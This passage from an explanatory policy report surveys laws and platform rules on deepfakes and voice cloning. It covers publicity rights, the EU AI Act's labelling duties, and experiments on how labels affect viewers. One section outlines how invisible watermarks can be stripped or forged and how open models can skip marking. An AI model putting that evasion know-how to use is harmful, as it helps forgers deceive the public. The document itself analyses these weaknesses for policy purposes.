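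Freezing a payment can still stop a fraud after the victim has been deceived. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to stop transfers worth $1.16 billion and managed to freeze $679 million, or 58 percent. Much of that money came from frauds that did not involve AI. Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers who are tricked into making domestic bank transfers, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. American banks usually owe nothing if the customer authorised the transfer. The British rule gives banks a reason to question suspicious payments, but customers may take less care if they expect a refund.

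Safeguards of this kind would have done little for the New Hampshire voters, who lost no money, but Lingo's settlement shows that regulators can usefully target carriers in such cases too. Individuals can take a similar precaution by hanging up and calling the relative or executive on a number they already have. This works unless the criminal has also taken over that person's phone.

Supporters of rules on AI reply that waiting for the fraudulent call is wasteful when toolmakers could prevent some of the cloning. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning services. Four had no meaningful check that the speaker had agreed, and some asked users only to tick a box. Requiring the speaker to read out a random sentence would be cheap and would stop people from cloning a voice from an old video. It would not stop a criminal who runs an open model on his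 own computer, and five of the six generators that Erscoi and Kinnunen used to make their synthetic clips were open-source.

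## Face and voice as property

Voice cloning can wrong the people it deceives, such as a family robbed over the phone, but performers and record companies object to the copying itself. They argue that a person's face and voice belong to her, so anyone who copies them without permission takes something from her, even if the copy deceives nobody and does not embarrass her. They want the right to refuse, to set a price and to sue.

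American law recognised a version of this idea long before AI. The "right of publicity" lets people control commercial uses of their name and image. It grew out of privacy law, but the Supreme Court explained it in economic terms in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). The case concerned a television station that showed a performer's entire human cannonball act. The Court compared the right with patents and copyright and described it as "having little to do with protecting feelings or reputation".

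Suppose a fan clones a famous singer's voice and releases a new love song, clearly labelled as AI. If fraud is the concern, he has done nothing wrong, because listeners know the voice is cloned. If he sold the song as her lost recording, the buyers would be the victims. Campaigners against sexual deepfakes would ask whether the song harms her dignity. A tender ballad may not, but an explicit song could, and it would harm an unknown woman's dignity just as much. If the singer's voice is her property, the fan has wronged her in all of these cases.

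Permission also works differently when a voice is property. If the singer once sold her record company the right to clone her voice, and the company now releases a song she hates, it has taken nothing she still owned, although the song may humiliate her and mislead her fans.

### A song and a strike

In April 2023 an anonymous producer calling himself Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song using clones of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices. It spread widely on TikTok and streaming services before Universal Music Group, both artists' label, had it taken down. Universal's legal position was weaker than the quick removal made it seem. American copyright protects a recording of a voice but not the voice itself, and it expressly allows people to imitate the sounds on a record. To have the song removed from YouTube, Universal relied on a short sample of a producer's signature sound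 at the start of the track. Singers had won cases over imitations before, including Bette Midler's 1988 case over a car advertisement, but Ghostwriter's song was not an advertisement.

Actors went on strike that July, and AI was one of the main issues. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, which had sponsored California's law on sexual deepfakes, said the studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the scans forever. The studios denied it. The agreement that ended the strike generally requires a performer's "clear and conspicuous" consent to a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of her voice or likeness. The consent must be in a separate document with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use.

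### Contract laws in California and New York

SAG-AFTRA and the California Labor Federation then sponsored a bill to extend similar protection to performers outside the union. Some performers had unknowingly signed away the rights to their digital likenesses, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602* (2024). One sample clause covered a performer's "actual or simulated" voice and likeness in all media, "throughout the universe and in perpetuity", for no extra pay. The staff analysis cites both "Heart on My Sleeve" and the strike as background.

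An early version of the bill required contracts to "clearly define and detail" every proposed use of a replica. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, objected that the bill would override the agreement that had ended the strike. The committee accepted most of the association's requests and replaced the stricter wording with the agreement's phrase, "reasonably specific description". Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2024, and New York adopted a similar law. Both have applied since the start of 2025. A companion California law lets the heirs of dead celebrities sue over replicas.

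The contract laws restrict certain clauses but do not give anyone a new right over her face or voice. They make a clause unenforceable if it lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and was signed without a lawyer or union to represent her. All three conditions must hold, so an unrepresented actor who signs a specific clause giving up her replica may have to honour it. The committee's staff thought such a clause would fail, but the wording does not support this.

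### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee went further and made the voice itself property. Rothman (2024) explained in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk* that legislators fast-tracked the bill because of concern about AI, particularly in the recording industry. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and Governor Bill Lee signed it in March 2024. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act takes its acronym from Elvis Presley, whose estate had shaped the state's earlier law.

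The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) extended a 1984 law that had given people a property right in their name, photograph and likeness. It added voice, including any "simulation" that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person, and covered uses beyond advertising and merchandise. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it, can now face a lawsuit. The plaintiff does not have to prove deception or profit. A song like Ghostwriter's would probably break this rule.

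The definition of voice does not mention computers, so a human Elvis impersonator who posts his act online could fall under the law unless one of its exceptions protects him.

The Act also covers software whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness. That would include a model trained to sing like Drake, but probably not a general service that clones whatever voice a user uploads, even though the service could produce the same song. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on the same terms as the artist.

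### The NO FAKES Act

Senators published a first draft of a federal law, the NO FAKES Act, in October 2023, six months after "Heart on My Sleeve". The version introduced in May 2026 was the bill's fourth, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The industry's influence on the bill is easy to document. Supporters include SAG-AFTRA, the record companies' trade association, the Motion Picture Association and YouTube, and the Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee* credits two years of advocacy by the Academy's members.

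The committee approved an amended text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), on 18 June. It gives every person a property right over "highly realistic" computer-generated replicas of her voice or visual likeness. This covers recordings in which she never performed and real ones that someone has fundamentally altered. The main rules are:

- **Publishers.** Someone who makes an unauthorised replica public is liable if he knows that she did not authorise it or deliberately avoids finding out.
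- **Toolmakers.** A company is liable if it knowingly supplies a product designed mainly to replicate specifically identified people without permission, but not merely because users can misuse a general tool.
- **Platforms.** A site that hosts users' posts becomes liable after it receives a valid notice, and it can avoid liability by removing the replica as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible".

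A licence must contain a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, the same phrase used in the strike agreement. The California analysis records where the phrase came from, and SAG-AFTRA backed both measures, so the connection does not rest on shared wording alone.

The sponsors also argued on grounds other than property. After the committee vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn said that AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass", according to her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Cruz, who had introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, alone blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September 2026.

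### Denmark's version

In June 2025 the Danish government and six other parties agreed to amend the country's copyright law. According to the Danish Ministry of Culture, they saw deepfakes as a problem for democracy and expected them to hurt performers badly, since almost anyone could now copy an artist's voice and appearance. They proposed to protect everyone against the sharing of realistic digital imitations, and to give performers separate protection for their performances.

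The Danish draft uses copyright law partly for practical reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act already has procedures for reporting and removing illegal content, and the draft would provide a legal basis for using them against unauthorised imitations (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A victim could report a video without first proving that it was defamatory or sexual.

According to *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (Preiss, 2026), the European Commission warned that the draft might breach EU rules and expand platforms' liability, and questioned whether intellectual property law was the right way to protect personal characteristics. Denmark missed the planned start date of 1 July 2026 and introduced a bill in October. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped that it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier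 af personer* (2026). Someone had once turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent. She wanted to secure people's right to their own body and voice, which is closer to an argument from dignity than from ownership.

The three measures differ most on whether the holder can sell the right and how long it lasts:

| | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | NO FAKES Act, June 2026 text | Denmark's earlier draft |
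|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | Every individual; a record company with an exclusive contract can also sue | Every individual, then heirs | Everyone, including foreigners |
| Sale and licensing | The owner can sell or license it freely | No sale during life; licences last up to 10 years | Sharing requires the person's consent |
| After death | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use | 10 years, renewable while in use, up to 70 | 50 years |
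| Exceptions | News, commentary, satire, parody and some others, as far as the First Amendment protects them | Similar, but none apply to sexually explicit replicas | Satire, parody, caricature, pastiche and social criticism, unless they are seriously dangerous misinformation |
| Status | In force since 1 July 2024 | Blocked in the Senate | New bill introduced in October 2026 |

Under Tennessee's law and the federal bill, keeping an artist's old recordings on sale counts as use after death. In Tennessee, a popular singer's heirs could therefore keep the right indefinitely.

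### Two voice actors go to court

*Lehrman v. Lovo* shows how far older law can protect a voice. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. According to their complaint, the buyers worked for Lovo, a text-to-speech company, but said the recordings were for research or internal tests. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. Lovo then offered its customers clones of both voices under invented names. Lehrman discovered his clone when he heard it on a podcast about AI and the Hollywood strikes.

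In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright did not cover the clones because it does not protect the sound of a voice. Oetken allowed the actors to pursue claims for breach of contract and under New York's consumer protection and civil rights laws. The civil rights law, which dates from 1903, forbids the use of a person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he assumed the actors' account was true.

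The ruling weakens the argument that performers have no protection without a new property right. New York's old privacy law could apply to a company that sold clones for profit, but probably not to a hobbyist who gave away a song made with one. The strongest case for laws like Tennessee's therefore concerns copies that nobody sells.

### Who gains from a right that people can sell

Critics such as Rothman have warned that a right to license one's own likeness may end up with the companies that performers depend on. A new singer has little bargaining power, so a label could make control of her cloned voice a condition of signing. In Tennessee she can sell the right itself, which the Right of Publicity Roadmap, a website that tracks such laws, describes as "freely assignable and licensable".

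Supporters of NO FAKES can point to its safeguards. Nobody could sell the right during their lifetime or lose it to creditors in a bankruptcy, and a licence for a child would need a court's approval and end when the child turned 18. However, the ten-year limit on licences would not apply to union agreements that address replicas. A licence holder, such as a studio, could also make many recordings within the ten years and keep using them on the same terms after the licence expired.

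Companies were collecting rights to performers' faces and voices before any of the new laws existed, as the "throughout the universe" clause shows. Without a legal right, a performer has little to withhold from a company that can already clone her. Whether she benefits from that right will depend more on the limits on contracts than on who owns the voice, and California's limits are weaker than their sponsors first proposed.

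### Parody and notices

All three measures protect parody, but not equally well. Tennessee's exceptions apply only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use, so they add little to what a defendant could already argue. The federal bill protects satire that is "consistent with the public interest", which leaves a judge to decide what that means. A documentary loses its protection if a replica creates the false impression that the person took part.

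Many disputes would never reach a judge. Suppose a politician sent a platform a notice about a video like Christopher Kohls's mock advertisement with Kamala Harris's cloned voice. The platform could avoid liability by removing the video, but if it kept the video up, it would risk liability if the parody exception didn't apply. Digital rights groups have made the same objection to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The sponsors of NO FAKES have since added a way for the person who posted the material to contest its removal. This is an improvement, but it helps less when a joke is topical for only a few days.

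Older publicity laws have coexisted with parody for decades, which is somewhat reassuring. But those laws mostly covered advertisements and merchandise, while the new ones cover almost any publication.

### The ordinary victim

MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026) quotes an industry statement that the bill would give the right to every American, "not just celebrities". The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* gives the example of a Baltimore high school athletic director who used AI to fabricate a recording of the principal making racist remarks. Police arrested him.

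The principal had lost his good reputation, and his voice had no obvious market value. A property claim would have let him sue, but he would first have had to find out who made the recording and pay a lawyer. Lehrman and Sage knew which company to sue, and they still waited 14 months to learn which of their claims could go ahead.

For people like the principal, the removal procedure is probably worth more than the property right, because a notice costs little and the victim can send one without knowing who made the fake. The federal bill's procedure is less demanding than the TAKE IT DOWN Act's because it sets no deadline in hours. But it covers non-sexual fakes, including the recording of the principal, which the earlier law does not require platforms to remove.

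## Labelling as the remedy: the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, relies mainly on labels rather than a property right that would let people refuse or license copies of their face or voice. Since 2 August 2026 it has required companies to mark AI-generated content and to disclose deepfakes. The reasoning is that a deepfake does harm by making people believe something false, so telling them it is artificial should prevent the harm.

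That reasoning holds only if the harm comes from viewers' false beliefs, not from the exposure of the person depicted. The label also has to stay with the content until it reaches viewers, and they have to notice and believe it. It must not make them too trusting of unlabelled content. If these conditions hold, labelling is attractive because it leaves satire, film effects and other harmless uses lawful.

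### The Commission's draft of 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 52(3) of the draft described a deepfake as AI-made or altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and that someone would wrongly take for genuine. The draft required anyone who used an AI system to make such content to disclose that it was artificial. The reason, given in Recital 70, was that these systems may pose "specific risks of impersonation or deception".

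The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few, set strict duties for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or policing, and left most of the rest alone. Angelica Fernandez, a legal scholar at the University of Luxembourg, noted that the Commission considered deepfakes a limited risk, so only a transparency duty applied.

The draft did, however, classify the software police use to detect deepfakes as high-risk. Critics found it absurd to regulate detectors more strictly than deepfakes. The official justification was that private companies would mostly make deepfakes while the state would run the detectors, and that people need protection from state surveillance. Łabuz (2023), in *Regulating Deep Fakes in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, called this unconvincing. A better argument for the classification is that a detector that wrongly calls a genuine recording fake could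 help to convict an innocent person or discredit a victim's evidence, and a defendant has little chance of checking the software. Parliament removed detectors from the high-risk list in 2023, and the final Act left them out. The Act still classifies systems that assess the reliability of evidence for the police as high-risk, so some detectors may fall under the strict rules anyway.

Warnings about deepfakes probably influenced the EU's decision to require labelling. Łabuz reports that in early 2021 Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee wanted disclosure rules to cover deepfakes because people could use them to blackmail others, fabricate news reports, erode public trust and influence elections. The Commission proposed the same remedy within months but named none of those harms.

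The choice of labelling has other possible explanations. The same article required chatbots to disclose that they are machines, so the Commission may have applied to deepfakes a general principle that people should know when they are dealing with AI. The Act also rests on the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market, which suits duties on products better than crimes against individuals.

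### What Parliament's own study recommended

In July 2021 Parliament received a study of the draft that it had commissioned from a group of European research institutes. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021) summarises the options in that study. Several of them concerned weaknesses in the labelling rule:

- The draft did not oblige toolmakers to do anything, so lawmakers could require them to build labelling into their products.
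- It did not specify what a label should contain or how it should look.
- It exempted deepfakes needed for freedom of expression, art or science, and a generous reading of these exemptions could leave many fakes unlabelled.

The study also warned that labels might not address the severe effects of non-consensual sexual deepfakes or political disinformation, and suggested banning some uses. Other options included classing deepfake tools as high-risk, giving victims legal and psychological help, and making platforms slow the spread of fakes.

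Thierry Breton (2022), answering a parliamentary question for the Commission in January 2022, kept to the original plan of labels with exceptions for law enforcement and free expression. The Bundesrat, the upper chamber of Germany's parliament, wanted stricter rules and suggested treating deepfakes as high-risk because they can covertly manipulate public opinion. In April 2022 the two committees leading Parliament's work proposed the same for deepfakes of existing people, arguing that these could both manipulate viewers and harm "the persons they are representing or misrepresenting".

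### Consent comes in and goes out again

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It rewrote the disclosure rule for deepfakes but did not make them high-risk. The amendment, shown beside the Commission's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covered depictions of people who appear to say or do things they did not, "without their consent". The label had to be clear and visible and, where possible, name whoever made the content.

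The consent wording most likely came from the lead committees' concern for the people depicted. It was the only part of the labelling rule that drew on the consent argument from the debate on sexual deepfakes, and it fitted badly. A politician who approved an AI video of himself giving a speech he never gave would have needed no label, although the video could have misled voters just as much. A sexual deepfake made without a woman's consent would have needed a label, but the label would not have helped her. Parliament had made the duty depend on consent, but labelling was a remedy for deception. Parliament's separate definition of a deepfake, in Article 3, did not mention consent.

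Łabuz also criticised the amendment for limiting deepfakes to depictions of people, which left out fakes such as the image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the New York stock market in May 2023. The final text, which member states and Parliament agreed on that December, restored objects, places and events to the definition and removed consent. The Act became law in 2024.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
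|---|---|---|---|
| What the content shows | Existing people, objects, places or events | People who appear to say or do things they did not | Existing people, objects, places or events |
| Consent | Not mentioned | Label needed only if the person did not consent | Not mentioned |
| Who must act | Whoever uses the system | Whoever uses the system, who should also name the maker where possible | The user (now "deployer") labels; the provider marks |
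| Satire, art and fiction | Exempt where free expression or the arts require it | A lighter disclosure that does not spoil the work | A lighter disclosure that does not spoil the work |
| Text | Not covered | Covered by the disclosure rule, but not by the definition of a deepfake | Covered by separate rules |

The final definition is in Article 3(60). It is close to the Commission's, but the word "appreciably", which had qualified the resemblance, now appears only in a recital.

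The most important addition was Article 50(2), which obliges providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that they are artificial. Parliament's study had suggested something similar, and several scholars had objected that the draft placed the whole burden on users. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had also made general-purpose generators a central issue in the negotiations. Article 50(4) contains the older duty to disclose deepfakes, which now falls on deployers.

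The recitals mention more dangers than they did in 2021. Recital 133 cites "misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception" and people's trust in information. This is good evidence that the warnings about trust and fraud made it into the law, at least as reasons for it. The sexual abuse of women does not appear there. In the University of Sydney's *Deep Fakes and the AI Act*, Łabuz called this the Act's biggest shortcoming on deepfakes and complained that legislators had not acknowledged the affected women even in a recital.

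### What companies have to do now

The duties began on 2 August 2026. A company that puts a new image generator on the European market has to mark its output from the start. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Commission originally proposed giving them until February 2027. Breaking either duty can cost a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

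Two documents explain how to comply. The first is a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June. The Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents it as a set of practical steps for providers and deployers. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance, and says it responds to the risks of deceiving people and eroding trust in public information. An early draft of the code proposed a common icon based on the letters "AI", or "KI" in German.

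The second document, dated 20 July, is the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). National regulators will consult the guidelines, but courts are free to depart from them. They matter most for the word "existing" in the Act's definition of a deepfake. Łabuz (2025) had examined the problems this word could cause in *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*. In 2024, for example, French far-right parties used unlabelled pictures of invented migrants, which may not be deepfakes on a literal reading because nobody in them existed. According to the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the final guidelines extend the term to subjects that could plausibly exist, as well as to digital replicas and distinctive personal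 characteristics.

The AI Act's exemption for personal, non-professional use also applies to the duty to label. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission interpreted this exemption narrowly, so that it does not cover someone who makes a deepfake of a mayor and posts it publicly. If regulators follow that view, many ordinary social media users will have a labelling duty they have probably never heard of.

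### A labelled sexual deepfake

Suppose a commercial website publishes a realistic fake sex video of an actress. The software that made it added an invisible watermark, so its provider has complied with Article 50(2). The website satisfies Article 50(4) by putting "AI-generated" across the top of the video, so every visitor knows the actress never took part.

Both companies have met their labelling duties, but the actress is no better off, because she objects to the lack of consent, not to any deception.

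Under Recital 137 of the AI Act, complying with the transparency rules does not show that the use of a system or its output is legal, so the actress can still rely on privacy or criminal law even if the video is labelled. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has also banned the supply of tools for making such videos. But between 2021 and 2024, the Act dealt with sexual deepfakes only through labelling, even though Parliament's own study had warned that labels might not be enough.

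### When a group photo becomes a deepfake

The definition also raises a problem for harmless images, because software alters nearly every digital photograph. A phone's camera fills in missing colours, removes noise and corrects distortion before the owner sees the picture. Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, asked at what point such processing produces a deepfake under the Act.

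One of their examples is Best Take, a feature on Google's Pixel phones. The phone takes a series of group photos and can replace a person's face with their face from another shot, so that everyone is smiling with their eyes open. The result easily meets most of the criteria in Article 3(60), because software has manipulated the image and it resembles existing people.

The remaining question is whether the picture "would falsely appear" to be authentic. Usually it would not, since the person did smile within a few seconds of the shot. But Meding and Sorge point out that the frames may be up to ten seconds apart, long enough for a mood to change. For example, the others may have laughed at a joke about one person, who then stopped smiling, but the finished picture shows that person enjoying it. Because that scene never happened, Meding and Sorge concluded that the picture may well be a deepfake.

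Google might still not have to mark the picture, because Article 50(2) exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing". It is unclear whether Best Take qualifies. Like panorama tools, it combines several shots, but Google advertises it as something special, and it changes facial expressions, which traditional editing tools did not do automatically. The disclosure duty in Article 50(4) has no such exemption, so a newspaper that printed the picture might have to disclose the edit even if Google did not have to mark the picture. A parent who sends it to relatives has no such duty, because that use is personal.

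Some Samsung phones add detail to photographs of the moon. Meding and Sorge did not think this normally produces a deepfake, because the moon really does look like that. A Reddit user found that the phone also added detail when he photographed a blurred picture of the moon on a computer screen. That image could count as a deepfake, because the added detail was not in the blurred picture.

They found a more serious problem in another exemption, which covers systems that do not substantially alter "the input data" or its meaning. They made two edited versions of a photograph of a person, one with a pistol added and one with the brightness around the hand slightly changed. Both versions differed from the original by the same average amount per pixel, 1.83 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. If the size of the change in the data is what counts, adding a gun is no more substantial than adjusting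 the light. They recommended deleting the words about input data and keeping the test of meaning. A court would probably reach that result anyway, since exempting a picture with an added gun would be a strange reading of a law against deception.

### Watermarks and signed records

Machine-readable marking generally uses two techniques, a watermark in the content itself and a signed record attached to the file.

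A simple watermark for pictures works as follows. The generator has a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 at random to each pixel. It makes the +1 pixels very slightly brighter and the −1 pixels slightly darker, by one step on the 255-step scale, which nobody can see. To check a picture, a detector subtracts the average brightness and then calculates

*score = average over all pixels of (brightness × pattern value)*

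The score is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the positive and negative terms roughly cancel out. If a picture has a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 steps, chance alone would move the score by only about 50 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.05. A score of 1 is 20 times that amount, so it almost certainly means the picture carries the watermark.

If someone crops the picture by a single row of pixels, this detector multiplies each pixel by the wrong value and the score falls to about 0. Commercial systems such as Google's SynthID use trained neural networks, and their watermarks can survive ordinary cropping and compression, but a determined person can still attack them. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added random noise to marked pictures and had an AI model redraw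 them. The pictures looked nearly the same afterwards, but the attack removed 93 to 99 percent of the watermarks made by RivaGAN, a relatively robust method, compared with no more than 3 percent for ordinary editing.

An attacker can also do the reverse and add a watermark to a genuine picture, as Mehrdad Saberi and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. A politician could use this method to make an embarrassing photograph test as AI-generated, which would give technical support to a false claim that it was fake, a form of the liar's dividend.

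There is also a dilemma about who should have the detector. If only the company that made the generator has it, a journalist may need to ask a dozen companies about one picture, but if everyone has it, forgers can keep altering a fake until the detector no longer finds the mark. Parliament's study described the same dilemma for deepfake detectors in 2021.

Signed records contain more information. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Software that follows the standard records which tool made a file and how the file was later edited. It also calculates a short code from the content, called a hash, and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the corresponding public key. If a single pixel has changed since the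 signing, the hash no longer matches the content.

A screenshot doesn't copy the record, and many websites strip such data from uploaded files. A valid signature shows only who signed the file, and the signer can be wrong. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer showed that it would sign an image it had not taken.

Watermarks and signed records partly make up for each other's weaknesses, since a watermark usually survives a screenshot but holds little information, while a signed record holds a full history but is easily lost. This is presumably why the EU's code calls for marking in several layers. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

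### Makers who will not comply

Łabuz's main objection in 2023 was that people who make deepfakes to deceive will not label them. He called it "obviously irrational" to expect hostile governments or malicious groups to follow disclosure rules, and cited the fake video in which Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainian troops to surrender. On this view, labels mainly burden satirists, advertisers and others who are not trying to deceive anyone. Researchers at the Hertie School in Berlin called the rules a "false promise of transparent deep fakes".

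Provider marking does not depend on the maker's honesty, because the generator adds the watermark automatically. A forger may not know the watermark is there, and removing it takes some trouble. The objection that labelling relies on honesty was stronger in 2023, because neither the Commission's draft nor Parliament's version required providers to mark content.

How well labelling works depends on the forger. Someone who makes a fake in a popular app and posts it within minutes will probably leave the watermark in place, and a platform that checks for it can add a label. A foreign intelligence service will use an open-weight model on its own computers. When a company publishes a model with its code, users can often switch off the watermark by deleting a line, as they could with the original release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The unmarked fakes are therefore likely to be the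 most carefully made.

Marking also does little against telephone fraud, although Recital 133 mentions fraud as a reason for it. A grandmother who hears her grandson's cloned voice has no tool to detect a watermark, and the watermark may not survive a phone line. A carrier or bank could perhaps check calls for her, but the AI Act does not require that.

### What labels do to viewers

Surveys show that people want labels. Łabuz cites research by Bitkom, a German industry association, in which 84 percent of respondents favoured marking deepfakes, although only 15 percent could explain what a deepfake is. Experiments on how labels affect people are less encouraging.

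Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When the researchers labelled headlines as AI-generated, participants thought them less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline as false. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

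The labels changed beliefs, as their supporters had hoped, but they did so regardless of whether the content was true. This is a basic limitation of rules like Article 50, which require disclosure of how something was made, while people usually want to know whether it happened. An image's origin doesn't settle that question, because a true story can have an AI illustration and an unaltered photograph can have a false caption.

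Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2023) asked more than 5,100 people in five countries which labels suited different kinds of content. "AI generated" worked well for identifying content made with AI but poorly for identifying misleading content, for which "deepfake" and "manipulated" worked better. An icon with the letters "AI" therefore suits the duty to reveal how content was made, but is a weak warning against deception.

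People may be influenced by content even when they believe its label. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages changed opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. The messages were arguments, not fabricated events, so learning their source gave readers no strong reason to reject them. But Clark and Lewandowsky found something similar with a fake confession on video, which viewers had strong reason to ignore.

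Labels can also change how people treat unlabelled content. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested fact-checkers' warnings on social media posts with 1,568 participants. Without any warnings, participants were willing to share 29.8 percent of the false headlines. When some false headlines had warnings, participants were willing to share 16.1 percent of those and 36.2 percent of the false headlines without one. They seemed to assume that someone had checked the headlines without warnings.

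Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) found a related effect with AI labels in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels on AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe the accompanying claims, whether true or false. When labels were in use, people found false claims more credible if they came with an ordinary photograph. This is worrying because ordinary photographs with false captions need no AI and remain outside the labelling rules.

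Some extra trust in unlabelled pictures is reasonable if most fakes are labelled. Suppose that 20 of every 100 pictures in a feed are AI fakes. If 16 of them are labelled, only 4 of the 84 unlabelled pictures are fake, or about 5 percent. If only 6 are labelled, 14 of the 94 unlabelled pictures are fake, or about 15 percent, and viewers have little reason to trust them more. Neither viewers nor regulators can currently tell what share of fakes is labelled. The duty to mark output from older systems has applied for only a few days, so there is no evidence yet of how much content in Europe is marked.

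### Labelling rules in China and India

China's nationwide labelling rules, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, took effect on 1 September 2025, before the EU's. Companies that offer generators must add visible or audible labels to content that could mislead people. They must also put hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and tell viewers whether a post is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label. The AI Act has no equivalent ban on removing watermarks.

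China also treats consent separately from labelling. Under rules that took effect in January 2023, a company that offers tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to get the consent of the person they are editing. The European Parliament had tried to cover both consent and labelling in a single sentence.

India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026. The rules cover realistic audio and visual content that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. They exempt routine good-faith editing, which the EU addressed only with a vague phrase. Toolmakers must attach prominent labels and lasting metadata where technically feasible. Large platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. Toolmakers must also try to prevent the creation of non-consensual intimate imagery, even if it is labelled.

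Both countries therefore place more responsibility on platforms than Article 50 does, and their rules cover ordinary users whom the EU may exempt. This makes it harder for malicious users to avoid a label simply by not disclosing that their content is AI-generated. It also requires companies to inspect everyone's posts, which gives governments with a record of censoring critics more control over what people publish. India's government first proposed that labels cover at least a tenth of the picture, but dropped the requirement after technology companies objected.

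## Platform rules on manipulated media

Social media companies began making rules about deepfakes eight years before the AI Act's labelling duty took effect. They can change their terms within days, and the First Amendment, which restricts governments, does not stop them from removing posts. Like lawmakers, they had to decide what was wrong with deepfakes, and began with the lack of consent.

### Consent in February 2018

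On 6 February 2018 Pornhub told Motherboard that it regarded deepfakes as nonconsensual content, like revenge porn, and would remove them. Twitter said the same day that it would suspend accounts that posted them, under its rule against sharing intimate images without consent. Reddit closed its main deepfakes forum a day later and extended its rule on involuntary pornography to cover faked images. These rules applied whether or not viewers believed the videos, so labelling a video as fake did not exempt it.

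The companies moved quickly because, like Virginia a year later, they already had a rule to extend. In early 2015, Reddit and Twitter had both banned intimate images posted without consent, after thieves published private photographs of celebrities. Motherboard's reporting was the immediate cause of the 2018 bans, but campaigners against revenge porn had pressed for such rules and so probably influenced the bans indirectly.

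The bans were hard to enforce. In April 2018 BuzzFeed News easily found more than 70 deepfakes on Pornhub by searching for the word. A site that lets anonymous people upload videos has no good way to learn whether the people shown in them consented. Pornhub dealt with this only in December 2020, when Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments and it took down millions of videos from unverified uploaders.

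### Letters from Washington

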